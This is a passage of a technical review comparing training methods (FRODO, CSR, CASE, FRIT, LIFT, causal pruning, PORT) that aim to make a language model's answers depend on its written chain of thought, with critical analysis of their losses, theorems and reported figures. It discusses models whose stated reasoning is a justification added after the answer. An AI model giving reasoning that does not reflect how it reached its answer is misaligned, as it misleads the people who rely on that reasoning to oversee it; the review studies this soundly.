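The gains are 7.7 points on StrategyQA and 2.0 on QuaRel. Paul and colleagues report an overall robustness improvement of 4.5%, slightly below the mean of these two figures. The counterfactual loss contributes most, and without it the indirect effect on QuaRel falls below the baseline's. Paul and colleagues noticed that in multiple-choice tasks the correct chains often contain the answer, so the baseline had already learned to copy it from the chain. That may be why FRODO gained so little on QuaRel.

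The indirect effect here is a drop in accuracy, so part of the gain may come from FRODO's higher accuracy on both tasks. The test also used chains written by GPT-4, not by FRODO's own writer. It shows that one model follows text written by another, which is also how FRODO works in use.

*CASE* later found much larger effects when it retrained FRODO on newer models, using counterfactual chains from DeepSeek-V3.2, and counted every changed answer instead of lost accuracy. On StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for 61.2% of counterfactual chains without FRODO training and 99.4% with it. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 62.8% and 96.2%. This is good evidence that the losses make the answer follow the steps when the altered chain resembles those in training.

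Results for the direct effect were less consistent. *CASE* measured it by changing the question, keeping the chain fixed, and counting how often the answer changed. On ARC-Challenge, FRODO cut the rate from 32.4% to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 38.2% to 46.6% for Qwen3-8B. None of FRODO's losses varies the question while keeping the chain fixed, so its training does not target the direct path from question to answer.

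### CSR's operator swaps

Akter and colleagues need neither a counterfactual chain nor the answer it leads to. In CSR, the model writes its own chain T for a question X and gives an answer distribution p(Y | T, X). An editing program then swaps an operator to produce an altered chain T′, and the model gives a second distribution for that. The loss is

L_total = L_task − λ · D_KL( p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X) )

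L_task is the usual loss on the correct answer, and λ, which is 0.5 in the main experiments, sets the weight of the second term. Minimising the total during training pushes the two distributions apart.

Like the log-probability score, the subtracted term has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. If we count only two outcomes, 36 and any other answer, a fall in the probability of 36 from 0.95 to 0.05 lowers the loss by 1.3, and a fall to 0.0001 lowers it by 4.3. Akter and colleagues smooth the probabilities near zero to limit this effect. They also tried the bounded Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gave nearly the same sensitivity on GSM8K (83.7% against 85.1%), so the unlimited reward for extreme changes does not seem to explain the result.

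Another variant pushed the model towards giving all answers equal probability after a broken chain. This is arguably the better target, since a chain containing a contradiction supports no particular answer. It raised sensitivity but reduced accuracy more than the KL version, which Akter and colleagues kept.

They found that random swaps were not enough, because a model can learn a rule about a particular symbol. They therefore trained an editor, a small six-layer network that proposes one to three edits per chain. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes an edit more likely in proportion to its reward:

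reward = validity + 0.1 · D_KL − 0.05 · (length of the edit)

Validity is 1 if a checking program, the verifier, accepts the original chain and rejects the edited one, and 0 otherwise. The divergence term favours edits that change the answer a lot, and the last term keeps edits short. For logic proofs, the verifier derives the conclusion from the rules. For short Python programs, it runs unit tests, and an edit is valid only if a test fails. If an edit isn't valid, the model trains on that example with the task loss alone. Training also begins with the task loss alone, so that the model can write sensible chains before CSR starts editing them.

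In mathematics, the editor soon came to change mostly late steps, with 72% of its edits in the last 30% of the steps, where they had the largest effect on the answer. CSR therefore trains mostly on changes close to the final line. A model that copies its answer from that line could be sensitive to most of these edits while ignoring everything earlier.

Another problem is that CSR, like a fixed-suffix test, keeps the later steps. If Tom's first step becomes 20 + 8 = 12, the written numbers still lead to 36, but the loss penalises a model for giving that answer. To avoid the penalty, the model has to respond to the error in 20 + 8 = 12 by giving an answer other than 36, which is closer to detecting errors than to following the steps.

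### What CSR's theorems assume

Akter and colleagues offer two theorems in support of the method. The first is that an edit to the chain moves the answer distribution, on average, at least as far as the changes used in two older measures. Comprehensiveness deletes a set of tokens from the chain, and sufficiency keeps only that set.

The theorem assumes that the edited tokens directly cause the answer and that no other token in the chain depends on them. It also assumes that the edit contradicts the smallest part of the chain that is enough to give the answer, and leaves the rest unchanged. In most chains of reasoning, other tokens do depend on the edited ones. Tom's second step uses the 12 from his first, so only an edit to the last step could qualify. Assuming that the edited tokens directly cause the answer also presupposes what the training is supposed to achieve, because if a model ignores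 its chain, no token in the chain causes the answer.

Even with these assumptions, the proof asserts its main inequality without deriving it. Deleting a line can easily have more effect than editing it. For example, if a line is edited to read 20 + 8 = 12, a model might copy the 12 and still keep its answer, but lose the answer if the line is deleted.

The second theorem states that CSR makes the answer far more sensitive to the chain than to any shortcut, meaning a feature of the question that lets a model guess the answer without reasoning. It assumes that the edits cover more than half of the operators, that λ is above some minimum, and that the edits have no causal connection to the shortcut. The proof concludes from the last assumption that the CSR term has no gradient with respect to the shortcut.

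That inference doesn't hold, because a shortcut can influence both answer distributions equally and still change the divergence between them. Even if it held, it would prove little, since a loss term that gives the shortcut no gradient would not weaken it. A model could answer from the question whenever the chain looks sound and pick some other answer whenever an operator looks wrong. It would do very well on the CSR loss without ever using its reasoning to find an answer.

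Akter and colleagues regard the theory as guidance rather than a guarantee. They had annotators mark 200 chains per dataset and found that the edited operators were true causes of the answer in 78% to 85% of cases for arithmetic, logic and multi-document questions. Reading a chain can show which operators the argument needs, but not which ones the model used.

### CSR's sensitivity results

The main measure is Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity, the percentage of correctly answered questions for which a logical edit to the chain changes the final answer. The table gives Akter and colleagues' results for Llama-2-13B. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and ProofWriter consists of logical deduction problems. The process reward model baseline trains the language model on scores for the correctness of each step.

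| Task | Standard fine-tuning | Process reward model | CSR, random swaps | CSR, trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 52.3 | 61.2 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 49.8 | 59.8 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter | 19.8 | 47.9 | 58.3 | 82.3 |

On GSM8K, sensitivity (how often the answer changes when an operator changes) rose from 22.4% to 85.1%. This is a large effect, but the test measures almost exactly what the loss trains, since the loss rewards the model for changing its answer distribution when an operator changes. The result shows that the optimisation worked, but it doesn't show that the new answers follow from the altered chains.

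The process reward model is a more informative comparison than standard fine-tuning. Its training included no edited chains, yet it still reached 52.3%, so rewarding correct steps alone may produce close to half of the rise on GSM8K.

The trained editor had an advantage of about 24 points over random swaps on each task, but it learns to find edits that change the model's answer. If it also supplied the test edits, sensitivity to ordinary mistakes would be lower than the table suggests. The effect was smaller with weaker verifiers but did not disappear. On GSM8K, sensitivity was 79.4% when 78.6% of the edits the verifier accepted were valid, and 71.8% when 61.3% were valid.

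Raising λ, the weight on the CSR term, increases sensitivity only up to a point. On GSM8K, sensitivity was 45.2% at λ = 0.1 and 78.3% at 0.3, and it peaked at about 85% for values around 0.5 and 0.6. At 1.0 it dropped to 78.9%, and accuracy also fell.

The measure also rewards answer changes that shouldn't happen. In 15.2% of the GSM8K test problems, the paper classifies the edited operator as having no causal role in the answer, so a model that used its reasoning should keep its answer. The CSR model changed its answer in 47.3% of these problems, and each change raised its score. When the edited operator did matter, the model changed its answer 89.2% of the time. The gap between the two figures is a better sign that the model distinguishes relevant from irrelevant steps than either figure alone, but Akter and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the model before CSR.

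CSR training on GSM8K produced smaller gains on new data. Sensitivity was 49.3% on SVAMP, against 28.1% for standard training, and 51.7% on the algebra problems of AQuA, against 34.2%. The gain was larger for edits of a kind absent from training. Changing "all" to "some" in GSM8K chains changed 64.2% of answers, up from 8.7%. What the model learned seems to extend more readily to new edits on familiar problems than to new problems. The gain was smaller still on less structured tasks. On questions that required searching for relevant passages, sensitivity rose from 18.3% to 34.9%.

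The results above are from the version of the paper titled *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*. The January 2026 revision is titled *Causal Consistency Regularization* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025), and its subtitle refers to "verifiably sensitive reasoning" instead of faithfulness. This narrower claim better matches what the test measures.

Some figures in *Inducing Faithfulness* are also inconsistent. The main table shows a rise on HotpotQA from 25.1% to 84.6%, or 59.5 points, but the introduction gives the rise as 60.6 points, and a table on efficiency shows sensitivity rising from 28.1% to 80.5%. The breakdown of GSM8K problems averages about 80%, not 85.1%. These discrepancies wouldn't reverse the finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

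### CASE's four datasets

*CASE* starts from a stricter idea of faithfulness. Once the chain is fixed, the question should make no further difference to the answer:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

Here z is the question with its instructions, x is the chain and y is the answer. In one example from the paper, the answer contradicts the chain. The question asks what students can determine just by looking at two fossils. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with a rival method, wrote that this gives the fossils' relative age, not their exact age, but then chose "the exact age of the fossils".

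CASE trains one model to write both the chain and the answer. Its training data consist of four equal-sized sets, shown here with the apples problem.

| Dataset | Question | Chain | Answer | What the loss covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 12, 24, 36 | 36 | Chain and answer |
| Counterfactual chain | Original | 28, 56, 84 | 84 | Answer |
| Biased question | Original, plus a remark that an MIT professor believes the answer is 84 | 12, 24, 36 | 36 | Answer |
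| Empty question | Removed | 12, 24, 36 | 36 | Answer |

The full loss is the sum of the corresponding terms, with z′ for the biased question, x′ and y′ for the counterfactual chain and its answer, and ∅ for the empty question:

L = −log p(x | z) − log p(y | z, x) − log p(y′ | z, x′) − log p(y | z′, x) − log p(y | ∅, x)

The counterfactual term serves the same purpose as FRODO's L_counter. FRODO has no equivalent of the terms for biased and empty questions, which train the model to keep its answer when the question changes or is removed but the chain stays the same. This should reduce the question's direct effect on the answer.

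Restricting the loss to answer tokens in the last three datasets matters because the same model also writes the reasoning chains. If the loss covered the counterfactual chains, the model would learn to write errors such as 20 − 8 = 28. With the restriction, the model receives those chains as context and learns only which answer goes with them. FRODO avoids the same problem by using a separate model to write the chains.

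DeepSeek-V3.2 generated both the standard and the counterfactual chains. To check the counterfactual chains, GPT-5.5 was given 500 examples from each dataset, and it identified the intended answer from the question and chain at least 99.4% of the time. The chains therefore indicate the intended answer reliably, but they are so clear that the model being trained often only needs to recognise which option the text favours.

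*CASE* also gives an information-theoretic argument for the losses. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer. For any model r that predicts answers from chains,

I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log r(y | x)]

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the chain. Training on empty questions raises the right-hand side. But the left-hand side is a property of the training data, which do not change. Training brings the bound closer to a fixed number, so the argument shows that the model gets better at predicting answers from DeepSeek's chains. Whether its answers depend more on the chains it writes for itself is a separate matter, which only tests on the trained model can settle.

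### Hiding the question from the answer

Training leaves the question visible, so the model can still use it. CASE therefore adds an attention mask when the trained model is in use. Attention lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, each of which is given a weight. The mask sets the attention score between every answer token and every question token to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the weight zero. The answer can then draw on the chain but not directly on the question.

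In multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible because the model needs them to choose a letter. In true-or-false tasks, the mask covers only 80% of the question because the model needs some of it to identify the statement to judge.

The mask leaves a link between question and answer besides the written text. The model could see the whole question while it wrote the chain, so its internal states at the chain tokens may hold information about the question that the words don't express. *CASE* acknowledges this and counts such information as part of the chain, which is a generous definition because someone reading only the text can't see that information.

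A stricter alternative is to delete the question and let the model answer from the text of the chain. *CASE* tried this with the same trained Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Easy, 99.4% of answers changed with a counterfactual chain, slightly more than with the mask. But 20.2% also changed with a counterfactual question, against 0.2% with the mask. This is strange, because a deleted question can't influence the answer. The answer options remain and could have changed along with the question, but they also remain under the mask. *CASE* attributes the mask's better scores to the internal states it preserves, which doesn't explain how a deleted question can directly affect the answer. The direct-effect score may therefore partly measure something other than the question's direct effect.

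### What the training did and what the mask did

*CASE* tested the training and the mask separately. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of answers that changed when a counterfactual chain replaced the original chain (higher is better). The second is the percentage that changed when a counterfactual question replaced the original question and the chain stayed the same (lower is better). All results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

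| Task | Neither | Training only | Mask only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.2 / 35.8 | 99.4 / 23.0 | 96.8 / 1.8 | 97.6 / 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 97.2 / 32.4 | 99.8 / 18.8 | 97.8 / 2.8 | 98.4 / 0.8 |
| LogiQA | 94.6 / 10.4 | 98.6 / 9.4 | 95.8 / 10.2 | 97.2 / 7.4 |
| StrategyQA | 61.2 / 38.2 | 99.2 / 22.6 | 63.6 / 47.0 | 83.4 / 48.0 |

Before any training, Llama already followed the counterfactual chain at least 94% of the time on the three multiple-choice tasks, which left little room for improvement. How much the chain appears to matter also depends heavily on the test. Replacing the chain on ARC-Easy with dots changed only 4.2% of the same model's answers. The model follows a wrong chain when given one, but it answers from the question if there is no chain.

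On StrategyQA, the only task here with much room for improvement, the training raised the share of answers that followed the counterfactual chain from 61.2% to 99.2%. Adding the mask then lowered the share to 83.4% and more than doubled the direct effect. Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern on this task.

Training alone raised the indirect effect and lowered the direct effect in all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks. Adding the mask lowered the indirect effect in 11 of the 12. It also lowered the direct effect in all nine multiple-choice combinations, but raised it in all three StrategyQA combinations.

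*CASE* attributes the StrategyQA results to masking too much of the question, which leaves the model unable to tell whether its reasoning makes the statement true or false. A test with different amounts of masking supports this explanation. As the mask grew from none of the question to all of it, the share of answers that followed a counterfactual chain fell from 99.2% to 74.6%, and the share that changed with the question rose from 22.6% to 65.0%. Because a model guessing between true and false with no information about the question would be expected to score 50% on the second measure, some of that information was probably reaching the answer through the chain's internal states, the route the mask leaves open.

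The very low direct effects on the multiple-choice tasks are largely a result of the design. The mask stops the answer from attending to the question, so changing the question will rarely change the answer, whatever the model has learned. Even without training, the mask produced most of the reduction, lowering the direct effect on ARC-Easy from 35.8% to 1.8%.

The indirect-effect test also has a weakness: DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the test chains from the same prompt that produced the counterfactual training chains. The test questions are new, but the style of reasoning and the way it leads to a different answer are familiar from training. Like CSR's evaluation, this test is close to what the loss trains, although CASE at least teaches the model a particular answer for each altered chain.

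The paper's main result is that CASE improves on the strongest competing method in each setting by an average of 37%. That figure combines the direct and indirect effects with the filler and early-answering tests, where the mask has its largest influence. On StrategyQA, FRODO did better than CASE on both the direct and indirect effects for all three models. With Llama, 99.4% of FRODO's answers followed the counterfactual chain and 5.0% changed with the question.

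FRODO's advantage did not carry over to other tasks, however. After training on StrategyQA, the FRODO version of Qwen3-8B changed 90.0% of its ARC-Easy answers when the question changed, compared with 40.4% for the untrained model and 1.4% for the CASE version. *CASE* presents this as evidence that its gains generalise, but its mask stays in place on every task and can alone explain nearly all of the transfer. With the mask and no training, Qwen3-8B also changed 1.4% of its ARC-Easy answers, and 97.0% of its answers followed the counterfactual chain, against 98.0% with the StrategyQA training.

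## Can fine-tuning on tested steps teach a model to write steps that matter?

FRODO, CSR and CASE train a model to respond differently when someone alters its reasoning. Another approach uses alterations to test which steps in a model's reasoning chains affect its answer. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the chains that do well on this test, in the hope that it will write more like them.

A weakness of this approach is that a step's effect depends on the model reading it as well as on the words. Writing 20 − 8 = 12 may determine one model's answer but make no difference to another that can do the subtraction without that step. Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce text like the selected chains, but its answers won't necessarily depend on that text as they did during the test.

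### Selecting whole chains

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried a simple version of this fine-tuning. They scored each chain of thought with a truncation test. Their metric was the area over the curve, which Lanham and colleagues introduced, but they calculated it for one chain at a time, using the probability of the final answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B either on all the chains or only on the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a control group of models on correct answers without any reasoning.

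The table shows how much GPT-3.5's answers depended on its reasoning after each kind of training. The margins of error are 0.02 to 0.03.

| Training data | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Correct answers only | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| All chains | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Highest-scoring chains | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

Training on the highest-scoring chains clearly helped only on LogiQA, where the score rose from 0.40 to 0.51. But training on all the chains had already raised it to 0.49, so selecting the best ones added only 0.02. Llama did worse. On AQuA and LogiQA, its answers depended less on the reasoning after training on chains than after training on answers alone. On TruthfulQA, Llama's score rose, but its accuracy fell sharply. Ley and colleagues concluded that the gains were marginal and didn't carry over from one dataset to another.

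The truncation test may be part of the problem. A chain could score high with several useless steps followed by one line that determines the answer, and selecting for high scores would favour such chains. Testing each step separately avoids this.

### FRIT

Swaroop and colleagues test each step. They have published two versions of the same project, with different training methods. The first, from September 2025, is FRIT, short for Faithful Reasoning via Intervention Training. It builds a chain as follows:

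1. The model writes a chain and an answer.
2. A program replaces one step with an unrelated fact, and the model writes the rest of the chain and an answer again.
3. If the answer changes, the original step stays and the program moves on to the next one.
4. If the answer doesn't change, the model rewrites the original chain from that step onwards.

Suppose the chain about Tom's apples begins "Tom has 20 apples". Replacing this step with an unrelated fact doesn't change the model's answer of 36, because the question already gives the number 20. The step fails the test, so the model rewrites the chain from there, perhaps starting with 20 − 8 = 12. If replacing the new step with an unrelated fact changes the answer, the new step stays.

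FRIT then uses DPO to make the model prefer a chain whose steps affect the answer over one whose steps don't. DPO's score for a chain r, given a question x, is

f(r, x) = β log [ p(r | x) / p_ref(r | x) ]

where p is the probability under the model in training, p_ref is the probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. Both chains in a FRIT pair end in the same answer, so the model can't lower the loss just by favouring correct answers. It has to change which steps it writes.

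Swaroop and colleagues ran three rounds of this fine-tuning, with 480 prompts in each. On GSM8K, the share of Mistral-7B's reasoning that counted as faithful rose slightly, from 63.2% to 66.6%. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 32.9% to 33.6%, which is within the margin of error.

One possible reason is noise in the test. The model samples new text after each replacement, so its answer sometimes changes by chance. If a useless step passes 10% of the time and the model can rewrite each step that fails, there is a 41% chance that at least one useless step passes within five attempts. Rewriting until something passes therefore selects useless steps that pass by chance as well as important ones. Repeating each test several times would reduce the problem but multiply the computation needed.

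### Why the labels go stale

FRIT labels each chain by testing the current model, but DPO then changes that model, so the labels become less reliable as training goes on.

For example, the model's answer to a question about Tom's apples may change when a program replaces the step 20 − 8 = 12, so the chain with this step becomes the preferred one. A few hundred updates later, the model may have learned to recover the missing 12 from the question. The step then no longer affects its answer, but DPO keeps making the same chain more likely. Likewise, a step in a rejected chain may start to affect the answer while DPO keeps making that chain less likely.

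Running several rounds limits this problem because each new round can test chains from the updated model. Shorter rounds would keep the labels more up to date, but testing a chain requires a new continuation for each of its steps. PORT, discussed below, avoids the problem because its labels depend only on whether a step is correct, and a step such as 20 − 8 = 12 remains correct however much the model changes.

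### LIFT's score and loss

The second version, from October 2026, is LIFT, for Likelihood-Based Intervention Faithfulness Training. It drops DPO and uses weighted fine-tuning instead. It also replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. Write q for the question, r₁ to r_n for the steps, and a for the answer. A program replaces step i with a fact r̃ᵢ, and the model writes new later steps r′. The score is

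sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, r̃ᵢ, r′)

LIFT keeps an altered chain only if this score is between 0.5 and 8. A score of 0.5 means the original answer has become about 1.6 times less probable.

The method's stated aim is to plant irrelevant facts, but when the model rewrites a fact in the style of the original step, its instructions call for content that contradicts that step. The planted steps may therefore be a mixture of irrelevant and contradictory ones.

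In outline, LIFT's loss is

L = −Σ_t w_t log p(token t | all earlier text) + c · KL

The weights w_t are larger for chains with higher scores. The correct answer has its own weight so that the model doesn't lose accuracy. The KL term penalizes moving too far from the original model's predictions, and the constant c sets the strength of this penalty. LIFT scores its training data in advance, so its scores can also become outdated as the model changes, but the penalty keeps the model closer to the one that produced them.

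### What LIFT trains on

LIFT trains the model on text that comes after a corrupted step, whereas FRIT trains it on chains whose original steps passed the test.

In the apples problem, the planted step might be 143 − 61 = 82, and the model might continue with 2 × 82 = 164 and 82 + 164 = 246. The answer 36 has become much less probable, so the chain passes the filter, and LIFT trains the model to carry on from a bad step like this one instead of correcting it. This example doesn't teach the model to write a better first step of its own.

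Swaroop and colleagues describe this as training the model to stay logically consistent while it writes new steps. That description is fair when the continuation builds on the planted step, as it does here. But the score only requires the original answer to become less probable, so a continuation that drifts away from the planted step and ends in a random number can pass just as easily.

The part of the loss that trains the correct answer may also counteract the rest of the loss. If the continuation has reached 246, training the model to answer 36 teaches it to ignore what it has just written. Consistent with this, removing the answer's part of the loss gave the highest dependence scores on every task but lowered accuracy.

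### LIFT's results

The table compares LIFT with fine-tuning only on final answers, for the two Qwen3 models. As before, the scores are average drops in the log-probability of the answer.

| Model | Task | Regeneration, answers only | Regeneration, LIFT | Fixed suffix, answers only | Fixed suffix, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 1.33 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.75 ± 0.13 |
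| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 0.54 ± 0.20 | 0.98 ± 0.25 | 0.36 ± 0.12 | 0.89 ± 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 1.12 ± 0.18 | 0.30 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 0.47 ± 0.16 | 0.91 ± 0.23 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 0.83 ± 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.58 ± 0.09 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.03 |

Every score rose with LIFT. On GSM8K, replacing a step made Qwen3-8B's answer about 1.8 times less probable without LIFT and 3.8 times less probable with it. Mistral-7B's regeneration scores went from 1.16 to 1.72 on GSM8K, from 1.04 to 2.01 on SVAMP, and from 0.07 to 0.72 on StrategyQA. These gains are much clearer than FRIT's, although the two versions measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

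The regeneration test is nearly the same as the procedure that selected the training data, so a rise there is to be expected. Swaroop and colleagues respond that scores also rose on the fixed-suffix test, which LIFT doesn't train for. Scores on a truncation test rose too. This only partly answers the objection, because the fixed-suffix test draws its planted facts from the same library. A model that has learned to react to out-of-place facts could do better on both the regeneration and fixed-suffix tests. The fixed-suffix scores on StrategyQA also remain very low. A score of 0.14 means that replacing a step lowers the probability of the answer by only about 13%.

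Shorter chains could also raise the fixed-suffix average. Suppose only the last step affects the answer and scores 3, while the other steps score 0. The average is 0.75 for a chain of four steps and 1.0 for a chain of three, even though the model uses its reasoning in the same way. Comparing chains of equal length would rule this out.

### The comparison model

Swaroop and colleagues compare LIFT with a model they fine-tuned only for final-answer accuracy, though they sometimes call it the "base model", which suggests it had no extra training. Training on answers could itself weaken a model's dependence on its reasoning, which would make LIFT look better than it is.

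Some evidence suggests that it can. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned three models on several sets of questions, mostly without reasoning steps. They then cut the models' chains after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and compared the answers given at those points with the final answers. After they trained Llama-3-8B on medical exam questions or on questions about everyday situations, its early answers generally matched its final answers more often, so its answers depended less on the later steps. The effect persisted when they varied how many parameters the training could change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed little change.

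One of their examples shows how this can happen. The task is to diagnose a patient with a painful eye and blurred vision. The original Llama discussed the patient's age, contact lenses and asthma, but still chose the wrong option. The fine-tuned model repeated much the same point in at least seven steps, that the patient had eye trouble and needed immediate attention. Cutting such a chain short removes almost no information, so the answer is unlikely to change.

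LIFT's models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, which makes Llama-3-8B the most relevant of the three. But the results of Ley and colleagues suggest the opposite. Training on answers alone barely changed GPT-3.5's scores, and on two tasks it gave Llama better scores than training on chains did. The effect seems to vary with the model and the data, and these studies don't show how large it was for Mistral or Qwen3. Dependence scores for the models before fine-tuning would settle the question, but LIFT's main results don't include them.

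LIFT trains on reasoning text and the comparison model doesn't, so some of LIFT's gain might come from training on any reasoning at all. Ley and colleagues found this on LogiQA, where training on unselected chains gave nearly the whole improvement. A fairer comparison would be with a second model trained on the same number of ordinary chains, with no planted facts.

### The funeral music example

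Swaroop and colleagues illustrate LIFT with a StrategyQA question about whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. The question comes with the background facts that funerals are sombre and usually involve no dancing, and that raves, where people play this music, are energetic and not sombre.

The model that the paper labels the base version of Qwen3-4B wrote four steps: the music is upbeat, funerals are sombre, the two don't usually go together, and playing it at one would therefore be unusual. It correctly answered "true". All four steps scored 0.000, so replacing any of them had no measurable effect on the answer. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that the answer was fixed before the model wrote the steps, and that the steps were a justification added afterwards.

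After LIFT training, the model wrote three steps: the music belongs to energetic events such as raves, funerals are sombre and don't involve dancing, and so playing it would be unusual. The answer was again "true", but the steps now scored 2.98, 3.06 and 3.02. A score of 3 means that the answer became about 20 times less probable, so its probability fell to at most about 0.05. On a true-or-false question, the model would then almost certainly switch to "false".

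Training did change the model's behaviour, but the change isn't obviously an improvement. The question still contains all the facts needed for the answer, so a careful reader who found one irrelevant sentence among the three steps would still answer "true", as the first model did. The trained model gives the wrong answer, which neither the question nor the remaining steps support.

The two chains are also very similar, and they set out the same argument in much the same order. Swaroop and colleagues argue that the trained model's steps build on each other more explicitly, but the small differences in wording can hardly explain a change in score from 0 to 3. Training mostly changed how the model responds to a disturbed chain, as one would expect from training on continuations of corrupted steps.

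The nearly equal scores are another warning sign. The first two steps repeat facts from the question, while the third states the conclusion, so we would expect their importance to differ if the model were using their content. Nearly equal scores fit better with the model reacting to any sentence that doesn't belong, though one example can't establish this. The scores here are also unusually high, about five times the trained model's StrategyQA average of 0.58.

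### Pruning the steps that aren't needed

FRIT rewrites steps that fail its test, but deleting them is simpler. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using two ideas from the theory of causation. A chain is sufficient if it leads to the correct answer, and a step is necessary if the model can't reach the correct answer without it.

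Their algorithm first checks that the full chain gives the correct answer, and stops if it doesn't. It then goes through the steps in order. For each one, it keeps the earlier steps, puts an alternative in place of the step, and has a model write the rest several times. The new text must differ in meaning from what it replaces, so that the model can't simply restate the missing step. A second model, the validator, checks each new chain. With k attempts, the step's score is

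score = 1 − (1/k) · Σ V(new chain)

where V is the validator's verdict. If 7 of 10 new chains are acceptable, for example, the score is 0.3. Steps that score above a threshold stay, and the rest go.

The formula, 1 minus the altered chain's success rate, is a shortcut for the quantity that Yu and colleagues define, the probability that the original chain gives the correct answer and the altered chain doesn't. The two are equal if the original chain always gives the correct answer, but the algorithm checks the original chain only once. If a chain leads to the correct answer 60% of the time both with and without a step, the step makes no difference to the success rate but still scores 0.4. The error should be small for chains that state their result clearly, since the model then nearly always gives that result as its answer.

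The validator checks whether a new chain is coherent and logically sound, as well as whether its answer is correct. A step can therefore count as necessary because the text reads badly without it, even if the answer never changes.

On easy problems, most steps were unnecessary. Qwen-2.5-72B's chains on GSM8K shrank from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0 when the same model wrote the alternatives. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, they shrank only from 12.5 to 12.3. This fits the earlier finding that models depend on their reasoning mainly when a problem is hard for them. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes far longer chains, and even on AIME problems their average length fell by more than half, from 157.8 steps to 68.3.

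Yu and colleagues also report that, in samples of 15 problems, the remaining steps have higher average scores than the original ones. Deleting the low-scoring steps raises the average almost automatically.

They then fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned chains, which people had also checked by hand. As a control, they trained the same models on the unpruned versions of the same chains. The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

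| Model | Steps, no training | Steps, full chains | Steps, pruned chains | Accuracy, no training (%) | Accuracy, full chains (%) | Accuracy, pruned chains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 77.2 | 54.7 | 33.1 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 78.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4 | 52.4 | 36.3 | 84.6 | 82.8 | 91.7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 62.1 | 65.8 | 28.7 | 85.8 | 59.8 | 86.7 |

After training on pruned chains, all three models wrote fewer than half as many steps as before, without losing accuracy. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain this, because control models trained on the full chains wrote many more steps. But the causal test may not have been needed, since chains shortened in another way, for example by asking a model to be brief, might have worked as well.

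Yu and colleagues measured only length and accuracy in the fine-tuned models. They didn't alter the models' new chains to see whether the answers changed, so we don't know whether the shorter reasoning has more influence on the answer. It may, if the models dropped their useless steps and kept using the others. But a model might also learn to write less and do more of the computation internally, and then each remaining step could matter less than before.

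Another problem is that the pruning experiments used large models such as Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, while the smallest models in the fine-tuning experiment have 1.5 billion parameters. A small model may need a step that a large model can do without. Labels from a different model may therefore be wrong from the start, whereas FRIT's labels become outdated during training.

### PORT's corrupted digits

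*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) uses corrupted steps in training to improve accuracy in mathematics, not to make the answer depend on the steps. The method starts from correct worked solutions and creates wrong versions of each step by replacing every digit with a random one. It then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the correct step.

In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. Given only the question, the model learns to prefer 48/2 = 24 as the next step over 32/4 = 19. Given the question and the correct first step, it learns to prefer 48 + 24 = 72 over 25 + 98 = 12. Given the question and both correct steps, it learns to prefer the answer 72 over 13.

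Lahlou and colleagues first fine-tuned Falcon2-11B, an open-weight model, on the correct steps from GSM8K, which raised its accuracy there from 54.7% to 55.4%. DPO with corrupted digits then raised it to 58.9%, and using three corrupted versions of each step raised it to 59.3%. On AQuA, which wasn't part of the training, accuracy fell from 31.5% to 30.7% after the first stage and then rose to 35.0% after DPO. The method gave no such benefit on ARC-Challenge, where questions depend less on arithmetic.

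Lahlou and colleagues also tried taking the rejected steps from weaker language models, but a weak model sometimes writes a correct step. In the Natalia problem, one rejected step correctly states that she sold 24 clips in May. Training against it teaches the model to avoid sound reasoning. To address this, they corrupted the digits in these steps too, but the results on GSM8K were still worse than with digit corruption alone.

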